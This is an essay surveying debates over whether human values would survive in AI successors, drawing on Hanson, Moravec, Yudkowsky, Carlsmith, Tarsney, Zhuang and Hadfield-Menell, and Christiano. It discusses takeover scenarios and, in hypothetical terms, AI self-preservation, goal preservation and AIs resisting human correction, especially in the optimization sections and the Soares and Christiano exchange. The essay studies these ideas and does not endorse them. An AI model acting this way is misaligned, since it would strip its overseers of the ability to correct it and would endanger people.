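# Whether significance, care and other human values would survive in AI successors that optimize

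## The hopes, and what it would mean for a value to survive

A successor is an AI system that takes over control of the future from humans or from an earlier AI system. Computer scientists and futurists have argued since at least the 1980s about how much of what humans value would survive such a handover. Some expect these values to survive. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". He argued that people want AIs that can deal with them and share their world, and so are giving AIs tendencies to express and value awe, laughter, love, friendship and art, along with markets, law and liberty. When those AIs help build better ones, he argued, they will tend to pass on the same traits.

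Hanson thinks people who fear AI as they might fear an alien invasion are making an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favors instincts to side with one's descendants, even very strange ones. He counts machines as descendants by widening the word "gene" to cover whatever in a person codes for their behavior and that of their descendants. This was mostly DNA for billions of years, but he holds that it has mostly been culture for at least the last ten thousand, and that an AI that takes up human culture therefore carries human genes.

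A blog post, *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), objects that this definition confuses separate lines of inheritance. Machines will inherit from human culture but not from human DNA, so a person who resists replacement is defending one lineage against another, not making a mistake. The post adds that Hanson's standard would also count the gut bacteria a person excretes as descendants. The post seems right that resisting replacement is not a mistake, but this does not affect Hanson's prediction, since culture could pass into machines whether or not anyone calls them descendants.

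The prediction has a different weakness. Hanson counts an AI as a descendant only if it inherits the tendencies, so calling it a descendant gives no reason to expect that it will. His comparison with space travel has the same weakness. He imagines someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth, for fear that the settlers' offspring will one day outnumber the people who stayed. The fear sounds silly because everyone assumes that the settlers are human and will raise human children, but people disagree about whether AIs would inherit human tendencies as those children would.

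So the argument rests on two factual claims, that people are now putting love and laughter into AIs and that those AIs will put them into others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, doubts the first. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that the AIs will have values much like human ones. Hanson's phrase "express and value" combines two different things. An AI could express something without valuing it, as a salesman can be charming all day for the sake of his commission.

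### Where the idea came from

The phrase "mind children" comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who published a book under that title in 1988. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, later recalled that the book forecast humanlike performance from ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, or around 2028. The book compared the machines of his day to newborns that still needed parental care. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture would no longer need human bodies to carry it, and would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec did not promise that people would still be around by then, and he described a future in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

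Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the phrase six years later. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) wrote that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He expected people to become machines themselves by replacing worn-out organs, then parts of the brain, and eventually the whole brain, so he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". He also asked what mind-children should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide their attributes. Minsky thus treated a good inheritance as something people had to work for, while Moravec's tide of culture and Hanson's chain of AIs building AIs come closer to a process that needs no guidance.

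The idea still has supporters. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) begins with a Silicon Valley dinner party whose host congratulated his guests, all AI workers, on belonging to the last generation that would have to think about having children biologically. Successionists, who hold that replacing humanity with suitable AI would be acceptable or good, need to say what "suitable" means. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, the podcaster Daniel Faggella asked Hanson what would make a "worthy successor".

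### Four hopes

Talk of children and parents encourages people to conflate at least four expectations, any of which could come true without the others.

Hanson hopes for continuation, in which the successors themselves go on loving, laughing and making art. This hope doesn't require living humans, so it could be fulfilled even if machines usurped humanity as Moravec described. But it doesn't quite guarantee significance, in the sense that lives and events matter to someone who experiences them. Moravec expected machines to develop a consciousness comparable with that of humans, and Minsky had no patience with attempts to prove that machines can never feel. If both were wrong, the successors might still compose symphonies without anyone experiencing them.

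Filial regard, the care of offspring for those who made them, is different because it is directed at particular beings. An AI might love music and feel nothing for the species that invented it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the model Grok, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he will remind Grok of humanity with the words "that's your daddy". He is counting on something like filial regard. Hanson's argument gives no reason to expect it, because although his list of inherited tendencies includes love and friendship, AIs that passed these on could direct them entirely at one another.

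Those who hope for parental care reverse the family roles, making the AI the strong party and humans the dependents. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed building such care into AI. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes an older version, in which human voters tax the robot industries and live on the proceeds in a "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Engineers would build the robots to enjoy their bondage, and Moravec cites the worker castes of social insects and self-sacrificing mothers as natural precedents for willing service. But his robots serve because their makers fixed their motives and human law binds them. Care is narrower than willing service, because it requires having as a final goal that another being fare well by its own standards. A servant who obeys every order and a parent who cares may act the same way for years,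 but they would act differently if the orders stopped or the dependent asked for something harmful.

The remaining hope is that an AI would keep people because it found them interesting, even if it felt no affection for them. Musk's theory, as Fortune (2023) reported it, is that a superintelligence would do so because it would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He told Patel that an AI whose mission is to understand the universe has to be curious, and that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops, since a planet with people on it is more interesting than one with only rocks. He also said he could not promise that an AI would adhere to the mission. Even if an AI were interested in people, its interest might not do them any good, since a butterfly collector can be interested in butterflies and still kill them.

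### Optimizers and their goals

Much of the worry about these hopes concerns AIs that are optimizers, meaning agents that pick whichever available action scores highest by some measure. That measure is the optimizer's objective, or its utility function when written as a formula. For example, a route planner that compares the roads to the airport and picks the fastest is a small optimizer. Its objective is travel time, so the beauty of a coastal road has no effect on its choice.

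Agents pursue final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals only as a means to something else. A student who learns Italian to get a job in Milan will probably drop it when the job falls through, while one who loves the language will keep it up, but nobody could tell them apart on any given evening of study. The distinction matters for Hanson's list because friendship and law are useful as well as good, and an AI might adopt them purely for their usefulness while humans are still in charge.

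Developers train today's AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them so that their behavior earns a higher score, rather than writing final goals into them line by line. The training objective is what this process rewards, and the learned goal is what the trained system actually pursues, including in situations unlike its training. Suppose trainers reward a model each time users rate an answer as kind. The model might learn to pursue its users' well-being, or it might learn to pursue high ratings. Both goals earn the same score as long as users judge accurately.

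The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any final goal can go with high intelligence. A superb planner could devote itself to curing malaria or to making paperclips. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine will be kind or see what is worth wanting. The thesis leaves open which goals are likely, so Hanson can accept it and still expect people to give AIs humanlike goals.

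Instrumental convergence is the claim that some things are useful for such a wide range of final goals that one can expect an agent to seek them without knowing what its final goals are. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) gives the usual examples in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Survival is useful for almost any goal, since an agent cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Resources and information also help with nearly every goal, as does keeping one's current goals. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has reason, given its current goal, to avoid becoming one that wants as few as possible, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

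Tarsney also tries to make the claim exact. He starts with a finite set of at least three possible outcomes. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1 and stands for the agent's final goals. A situation is a decision tree *t*, and by choosing a strategy the agent chooses one lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes, from the set *L*(*t*) that the tree makes available. Reaching the tree is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in it:

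*u*(*t*) = max *u*(*l*), taken over all lotteries *l* in *L*(*t*).

To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws *u* at random from a distribution that favors no outcome over another and rules out no utility function.

A small example shows why the claim has some truth to it. An agent must pick one of two doors. The first lets it choose between outcomes A and B, and the second gives it outcome C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, and we ignore ties, the agent will pick the first door two times in three. We can work this out without knowing what the agent wants. But if the second door instead offers a choice between C and a fourth outcome, D, the odds become even, and the idea that agents seek power doesn't predict which door the agent will pick.

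Tarsney proves the much more general result that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, predicting what an agent will do requires knowing its actual goals. Two other philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, had already argued that the support for convergent power-seeking is weaker than its popularity suggests. Tarsney finds convergent power-seeking more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and a successor would be in that position. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but he is skeptical of arguments that any sufficiently capable agent must do so, and conclusions about optimizers apply to successors only to the extent that successors optimize.

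### Where a value can be lost

Value transfer means giving a successor a human value as a lasting final goal. "Lasting" has to allow for some change, because human values have changed too. In a dialogue in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, "Katja" suggests that instrumental values change a great deal while a core, such as valuing happiness, stays much the same. "Robin" replies that ancient people did not care much about happiness compared with people now, and that anthropology shows how much human values can change.

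Carlsmith offers a way to tell loss from growth. Suppose someone could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong. Then Aristotle would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had stopped later people from abolishing it. On this view, a value survives a change if its earlier holders would accept the change on reflection, and is lost if the change would still horrify them. Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how human values changed, and he expects them to keep drifting with or without AI. Carlsmith answers that if the drift really leads to a future that is worthless by present standards, people who care about the future have a reason to exert more control over it, and no reason to relax about AI. Which changes count as losses is a question for moral philosophy that no experiment will settle.

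Most of the remaining disagreement is about matters of fact. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly over causes and forecasts. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about questions such as how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers guests on only one podcast, but its finding is a reason to ask at which step a value would be lost and what evidence could show it.

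Human values may never get into AI successors in the first place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the link between what an AI is trained for and what it ends up caring about is complicated, and perhaps unpredictable even in principle. For example, evolution gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar carries energy, but humans now enjoy sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost none. Hanson (2025) objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He also doubts that past training is useless for predicting later wants.

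Readers continued the dispute in the comments on a repost of Hanson's essay. Falk Lieder argued that the taste for sucralose was predictable, since an evolved detector for useful food will respond to anything that resembles such food closely enough. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, comedy, chess or monasticism from selection pressures. His examples are awkward for both sides, because they suggest that training can produce wants no designer foresaw, and they also include some of the things people most hope will survive.

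Training experiments give the most direct evidence about this stage, because researchers know what the training rewarded and can compare it with what the system does afterwards. They still have to infer the system's goal from its behavior. Design proposals such as Hinton's also belong here, as attempts to give the system the right goal from the start.

An AI may also acquire a value in training that then fails to affect what it does. Generalization is the carrying over of learned behavior to situations that training did not include, and Moravec described a failure of it in 1993 without using the word. In his forecast, engineers build the laws of human society into the character of robot companies. Some of these companies lose their parent firms and end up alone in space, where they keep the laws but rarely meet a situation to which the laws apply. Tests in unfamiliar settings and the conduct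 of models already in public use show how far a taught value generalizes. But no model has yet held power over humanity, so for that case people have to rely on arguments about what an optimizer would do with so many new options.

A value could also be lost when an agent alters itself or builds another. Moravec expected the inbuilt laws to fade further as the companies redesigned themselves with no human voters to direct them. An optimizer has a reason to prevent such changes to its goal, the same reason the paperclip maker has for guarding its love of paperclips. This is called goal preservation, and Hanson's second step needs something like it. But it protects whatever goal the agent has, so a successor that had picked up something close to human love, but not the same, would preserve that instead. An agent may also fail to preserve a goal it wants to keep. If a value had a 99 percent chance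 of surviving each rebuild, independently each time, it would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred. Proofs about idealized agents bear on whether an agent would try to pass its goals on, and experiments in which one model shapes another bear on whether present systems succeed.

Competition can remove a value even if every AI keeps its goals perfectly, because AIs with other goals may multiply faster. Moravec, who also saw this, imagined machines with a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles. These constitutions would evolve by Darwinian selection as some variants spread and others died out. He still thought decency had a decent chance of surviving, because a reputation for honest dealing is very useful among immortals with perfect memories. Such selection would protect traits that help an AI compete, but nobody knows whether laughter is one of them.

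In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism will evolve "more adaptive AI cultures" and worries that laws tying AI to human culture would prevent this. A reader asked why anyone would want that, when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out of the loop. The same tension was already present in his 2023 Quillette essay, whose subtitle calls for freeing our artificial descendants to choose what they will become, but whose argument depends on their staying recognizably like us. He may be right that they will do both, but selection strong enough to reshape AI cultures would not necessarily spare love and art.

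Biology offers one encouraging case. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom a reader quoted in the discussion of Hanson's 2025 essay, points out that dogs evolved under selection too, and that most became friendly because breeders wanted friendly dogs. AI companies likewise try to eliminate conduct that their customers dislike. Boudry's test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. AI meets that test as long as people decide which systems get built and released, but they would no longer decide this for a successor.

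## Arguments from optimization: what an optimizer keeps and what it discards

Once people could no longer choose among AI systems, what lasted would depend on the successor's objective and on how hard it optimized.

The usual argument that most human values would disappear under an optimizing successor does not assume that the successor is hostile. An optimizer ranks its options only by its objective, and almost everything takes up land, energy, matter or time that it could use in some other way. If songbirds don't count toward its objective, keeping them uses up resources for no gain, unless they help to produce something that does count. Even then, it will keep them only until it finds a more efficient way to get the same help. So under strong optimization, a feature of life lasts only if it counts toward the objective or is the most efficient means to something that does.

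Farmers kept plough horses in great numbers while horses were the cheapest way to pull a plough, and gave most of them up once tractors were cheaper. Many of the horses left in rich countries belong to people who simply like horses. A feature can also last because removing it isn't worth the effort, as moss lasts on a roof. But this protects a feature less as the optimizer becomes more capable, because a capable optimizer can clear things away with little effort and has more uses for the space.

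In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) retells a case from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to plant timber trees at exact intervals and clear away the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for the next century. Bushes, fruit, nuts, mosses, mushrooms and the habitats of game disappeared, since none of them counted as timber. After several generations, the forests began to die. The soil had degraded without leaf litter and varied plants, and the uniform trees had little resistance to disease and storms.

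Schmer-Galunder concludes that people who optimize a complex system by a narrow measure destroy the conditions that sustain it. An intelligent successor would want to avoid the foresters' mistake and might therefore preserve the variety that its projects depend on, but it might preserve nothing more. When the foresters repaired the forests, they restored what the timber needed, partly with chemical substitutes. They brought in fertilizers, insecticides and fungicides, and reintroduced birds and insects. A forester who had understood the soil from the start would have kept the useful insects but would still have had no reason to keep the mushrooms.

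### The mind that lacks only boredom

The best-known statement of the worry is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. He claimed that any future not shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals, including the standards people use to revise them, "will contain almost nothing of worth". In later debate, "value fragility" means the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values contains almost nothing of worth.

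His main example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. He adds a mind that wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they are true, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. He also imagines an agent that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. He says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible.

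Yudkowsky argued that an optimizer needs only a limited amount of exploration, after which it does best to repeat the best option it has found. He was anticipating the natural objection that any intelligent agent should develop boredom because it stops animals from getting stuck.

For example, suppose a diner lives in a city where restaurants are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and has found one that scores 99. The average restaurant scores 50, so a diner who tries a new place at random should expect to lose about 49 points that evening. The new place has a 1 percent chance of being better, by half a point on average, so the expected gain is 0.005 points at each later dinner. Trying it is worthwhile only if the diner has more than about 9,800 dinners left, or 27 years. The number of places worth trying grows only with the square root of the number of dinners. With a million dinners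 ahead, the diner should try roughly a thousand places and then always eat at the best one.

A human diner would tire of that restaurant within weeks, because people value novelty for its own sake and enjoy a repeated pleasure less. The optimizer explores only as a means to its goal, so it stops when exploring no longer helps. Exploration would stay useful for longer in a changing world, but the optimizer would study whatever threatened its plans and would have no particular reason to look for new jokes.

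These cases show only that some single omissions could spoil a future otherwise close to what people want, not that most small errors would. Yudkowsky himself wrote that only some "single blows" would shatter all value. The cases also persuade only readers who share his judgment of them. In the boredom case, someone still experiences the replayed bliss, so significance survives, and a person who thinks pleasure is the only thing worth having could regard this future as a triumph.

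Some readers suspect that all this is parochial, and that a galaxy of strange beings absorbed in their own projects would be a fine outcome even if people today couldn't understand it. Yudkowsky agrees that it would be fine, but argues that this preference for variety and wonder is itself a human value, so such a galaxy will come about only if something with that preference works to create it. Moving beyond present morals toward something better, rather than something random, also requires a standard of what is better, and he wrote that this standard exists only in human brains.

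The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn the patterns of text that people wrote. If he is right, the standard no longer exists only in brains. But a system can represent a value without pursuing it, as a novelist can understand a murderer's aims without sharing them.

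### A theorem about omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) express this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human can change the world only through a robot and cannot list for the robot everything that matters.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, each a number giving the amount of something the human cares about. The human's utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever any attribute rises. The world can't supply unlimited amounts of everything, so a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. It then keeps changing the world to increase the proxy, which approaches its highest feasible value or, if there is none, grows without limit.

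They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly to make room to raise an attribute that its objective includes.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. So they ask when the human is certain to end up badly off. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low. They prove that the robot will eventually push the human's utility down to *u* or below if two conditions hold:

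- The set of feasible states worth at least *u* to the human is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof starts with the state that scores highest on the proxy among all feasible states worth at least *u*. From there, the robot can take a little more from the omitted attribute, give it to a rewarded one, and score higher. The new state must be worth less than *u*, since no feasible state worth at least *u* scores that high. A robot that raises its proxy score far enough therefore ends up below *u*. The compactness condition holds, for instance, when utility and the constraint are both sums over the attributes and each additional unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses.

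Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are easier to measure.

In a made-up example, revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. Optimization could at first raise it to as much as 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the proxy still rewards further gains in revenue and engagement, so the system continues until these reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the system would have looked like a success from its early results.

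Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that omitting a good from the objective can make utility arbitrarily low, because they let the minimum amount of that good be arbitrarily low. If the minimum is zero, the loss depends on how the goods combine to produce utility. Suppose four goods share a budget of 100 units and the objective omits one of them. A planner who valued all four equally would give each 25 units. The optimizer gives 33.3 units to each of the three goods it counts and nothing to the fourth.

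If true value is the product of the four amounts, omitting one good reduces it from 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 to zero, and a single omission would also reduce it to zero if there were a hundred goods. If true value is the sum of their square roots, the omission reduces it only from 20 to about 17.3. A budget of 75 units, divided equally among all four goods, would also have given 17.3, so the omission is as harmful as losing a quarter of the budget. With a hundred goods, omitting one would be as harmful as losing a hundredth of the budget.

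Fragility thus depends on whether values are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the others. Yudkowsky's cases are persuasive to the extent that novelty, truth and consciousness behave like factors in a product. Consciousness is the strongest case, because making a symphony longer doesn't make up for having no one to hear it. Chess seems more like one term in a sum, because a future that had everything else people value would be only slightly worse without it. Omitting a single value would therefore probably destroy most of the future's value in some cases, but not in many others. An objective that included every value but gave some too little weight would be a different case.

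Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is also limited by its assumption that more of any attribute always leaves less room for the rest. This rules out cases where an omitted good helps to produce a rewarded one, as leaf litter helps to produce timber. The theorem therefore covers only omitted goods that compete with rewarded ones, and does not cover those that survive because they are useful.

They also prove that two changes to the setup can prevent the harm. A robot that leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it found it can only make the human better off, provided the proxy values the remaining attributes as the human does. This restraint is hard to specify when nobody can list the attributes. Alternatively, the human can keep replacing the proxy, each time rewarding the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared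 with the human's corrections, and does not interfere with them. Humans can no longer count on making such corrections once an AI has taken control of the future.

### How hard the optimizer has to search

A successor might have every human value, but each in a slightly distorted form. Carlsmith considers this possibility in *An even deeper atheism* and identifies "extremal Goodhart" as the closest thing to a formal argument for the fragility of human values. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A slightly wrong measure may agree with the right one about ordinary options but disagree with it across the far larger range that a powerful optimizer can search. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random.

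For example, suppose that one option in a million has an error in its score, and that these errors vary enormously in size. An optimizer that compares a thousand options will almost never encounter an error, so it will choose something good. One that compares a billion will encounter about a thousand errors and choose an option with one of the largest, which is likely to be mediocre.

But wider search doesn't always do this. Suppose true worth and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. Then an option's expected worth is half its score, however high the score, and the winner of a wider search is still better on average. So an imperfect measure makes value fragile only if its errors become large, compared with real differences in worth, among the options that score highest. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, and he notes that its supporters need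 to explain when and why the two measures diverge.

How extreme the optimization must be to cause harm also depends on how much the AI's values differ from human ones. An AI that wanted only paperclips could ruin the world for people without searching very hard, because even a modest effort to turn resources into paperclips takes them away from nearly everything else. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of kindness might act like a kind person for a long time. The distortion would show when the AI gained options that no kind person has had, such as redesigning the people it was being kind to.

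Carlsmith also points out that the argument doesn't require values to differ by any minimum amount, so it ought to apply between people as well. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. In ordinary life the two groups agree about most things, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them between those stations. Beyond that stretch, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

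If small differences always had this effect, nobody could safely hand the future to another person, or even to a later self who had read a moving book. Carlsmith follows the reasoning to this conclusion but rejects it, because he thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips. This might be because people's values converge when they reflect for long enough, but Carlsmith calls that hypothesis strong, convenient and so far undefended.

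His judgment about other people seems reasonable, though nobody has tested it, because no ruler has ever been able to rearrange the world without other people's help. If he is right, value can survive differences as large as those between many people, and what matters is how much more an AI's values would differ from human ones. If he is wrong, preventing an AI takeover would save much less than people assume, because whoever ended up in charge would also have slightly wrong values by almost everyone else's standards.

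### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson objects that the same reasoning would condemn any changed descendants. He is responding to two premises he found in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book: that we can infer little from a mind's selection or training about what it will want in new circumstances, and that few possible minds feel joy or embody value in any way.

Some people told him that AI will change faster than humans. He replied that human culture also changes quickly, and that he didn't see why speed in clock time should matter more than speed relative to the events that creatures live through. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's. He thought the difference was much smaller than they claimed, because culture makes humans quite pliable.

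Hanson is also less troubled by changes in values than his opponents are. The LessWrong post *value deathism* quotes him as saying it is "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. Someone who accepts that much change will find fewer futures worthless. But his objection doesn't depend on this attitude, because someone who opposed any change in values could still ask why the argument singles out AI.

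Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Hanson's essay that valuable things can last "by the will of fun-loving sentients to make other fun-loving sentients". He compared minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working engine, and random changes to a good engine's blueprint will ruin it. But an engineer who understands engines can improve the design.

The comparison answers the charge that the argument condemns all change. Yudkowsky can hold that value is rare among possible minds and still expect it to last wherever minds that have it deliberately and competently build others that have it. But his conclusion about AI then depends on whether AI developers can deliberately build such minds. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they can't, because developers can't foresee which motives their training will produce. That is a claim about present training methods, and the rarity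 of value among possible minds doesn't establish it.

The engine comparison fits human history less well. No engineer planned the cultural changes of the last ten thousand years, yet people still laugh, sing and love their children. Yudkowsky might reply that people in all those cultures had nearly the same brains, and Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard culture as minor compared with DNA. If similar brains kept human values from drifting too far, human history offers little reassurance about machines that lack such brains. It offers more if culture did much to preserve those values, because AIs learn from human culture.

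Hanson and Yudkowsky agree about more than their exchange suggests. In 2023 Hanson hoped that AIs with human tendencies would build further AIs with the same tendencies. Yudkowsky describes the same process, and he would presumably welcome it if the first AIs really had those tendencies. They disagree about whether the first AIs would have them.

Hanson raised three more specific doubts. He thinks that joy may be common among minds, that past training must allow some prediction of later wants, and that people may have a long period in which to react to what AIs do and reward the behavior they like. He gives little argument that joy is common, and people could predict some of an AI's wants and still miss the ones that matter most. The doubt about timing is the strongest, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on repeated correction supports it. In their model, a human who can only partly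 describe what matters still gains from an optimizer, as long as the corrections keep pace and the optimizer permits them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to become powerful enough to stop accepting correction, and if that happened early, people would not have the long period Hanson describes.

### Whether a successor would be a pure optimizer

All these arguments are about agents that maximize a single objective. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, calls such an agent a "wrapper-mind" if its final goal is fixed from the start and the rest of its thinking serves that goal but can never revise it. He agrees that a wrapper-mind with almost any goal would be a catastrophe for everyone else, but he doubts that intelligence has to take this form.

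Nostalgebraist argues that human values change as people learn more about the things they value. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of an exotic kind of magnet at thirty. A wrapper-mind, whose goal stays fixed, would apply the powers of the thirty-year-old, and later of something far cleverer, to what the eight-year-old meant by "spaceship". It might understand that the goal was childish, but it would pursue it anyway. Nostalgebraist notes that humans are the only known beings of human-level intelligence and that they are not wrapper-minds. As far as he could tell in 2022, most machine-learning models weren't either.

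Vladimir Nesov replied under the post that this settles little about the long run. He expects other agents to become wrapper-minds or build them, because consistent decision-making pushes in that direction and because an optimizer with a fixed goal is the best tool for achieving goals. The AI researcher Alex Turner asked what this pressure was and where it came from, since nobody had observed a trained system with one goal that governed it in every situation. Tarsney's doubts about whether capable agents must maximize expected utility also apply here. Nesov may be right, but he needs to explain why an agent with many changeable values would hand control to something that ignores most of them.

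Even if Turner is right, a successor that was not a wrapper-mind could still be dangerous. Donald Hobson, another commenter on nostalgebraist's post, imagined a paperclip maximizer that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Its goal can change, but not in response to a moral argument. He thinks only a tiny fraction of AIs with changeable goals would revise them as people do, in response to experience and reasons. Changeable goals help human values survive only if the changes tend to be ones humans would endorse.

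Heylighen instead draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many interconnected variables within acceptable limits, as a body does with temperature, water and blood sugar. An animal that has drunk enough stops drinking. Heylighen adds that living things have many such values, which often conflict, so when one motivates an extreme plan, others counteract it. Fear can stop a hungry animal from approaching food, and a wish to lose weight can stop a person from eating more.

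An agent of this kind would treat the budget of 100 units differently. If it needed at least 20 units of each of the three goods it tracked, it would use 60 and could leave 40 alone. The fourth good might then survive, though the agent would have no reason to protect it. But the agent might also claim the remaining 40 units as a reserve, since a larger reserve makes it more certain that the three goods will never fall below 20. Limiting what the agent wants therefore leaves more for everything else only if the agent is also content with being reasonably sure of getting it.

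Competing values would keep a successor from pursuing any one of its aims to an extreme, but none of those aims need involve people. A successor with fifty conflicting interests could balance them sensibly and still not value human beings.

Heylighen also argues that a pure optimizer is impossible in practice. An open world contains so many interacting variables that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome, so nobody could write down a complete utility function, and no agent could maximize one by searching through all its options. He is right that exhaustive search is impossible, but an optimizer can do damage without it. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game, and the German foresters transformed whole landscapes with a measure that covered little more than timber. That nobody can write a complete objective is one more reason to expect incomplete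 ones, which are the subject of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

A commenter on nostalgebraist's post, "interstice", suggested a way to combine the two pictures. A mature civilization of many humanlike AIs that bargained with one another might behave, as a whole, as if it were maximizing a single objective. But building such a civilization could be safer than writing that objective directly, because a small mistake in the objective might destroy everything of value, while a small mistake in the design of the AIs might still lead to a bargain that people today would be glad of. Interstice offers this as an intuition. The argument assumes that the AIs start with humanlike values, since bargaining lets each party protect only what it already cares about.

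## Whether a little care, or an interest in humans, would be enough

If a successor compromised among many aims, people might do well even if only one small aim concerned them. Some researchers think that a successor is likely to care about people at least slightly, and that this might be enough to keep them alive because doing so would take so few resources.

Nate Soares began one round of this dispute with the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argued that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them without malice. It could burn the biosphere for fuel, and even if it didn't, Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. The AI would also have a reason to remove humans, who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. Soares thought that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grew more capable,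 would be almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. Most of the gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping Earth livable might delay the AI by about a month. Because the gain would be so small, even a very weak preference about people, for or against them, would outweigh it.

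A trillionth of what humanity earns in a year is about $100. Christiano thinks most societies would willingly spend much more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

### Why a mind might be slightly kind

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean helping existing weak beings get some of what they themselves want. Humans are the only minds of human-level intelligence that anyone has observed, and he estimates that they would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to this. Given that one example, he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. Developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward the AIs for treating users well.

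He also argues that a mind with many mixed preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If a mind has a million preferences, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63 percent. But preferences that come out of the same training are unlikely to be independent. If that training never produces kindness, having more preferences doesn't make a kind one more likely.

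Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a series of accidents, such as early humans needing to trade favors and understanding other people partly by feeling what they felt. He concludes that aliens would probably not be kind and that AIs almost certainly won't be. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same accidents. He argues that if ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, kindness has many sources, and other minds will probably have some of their own.

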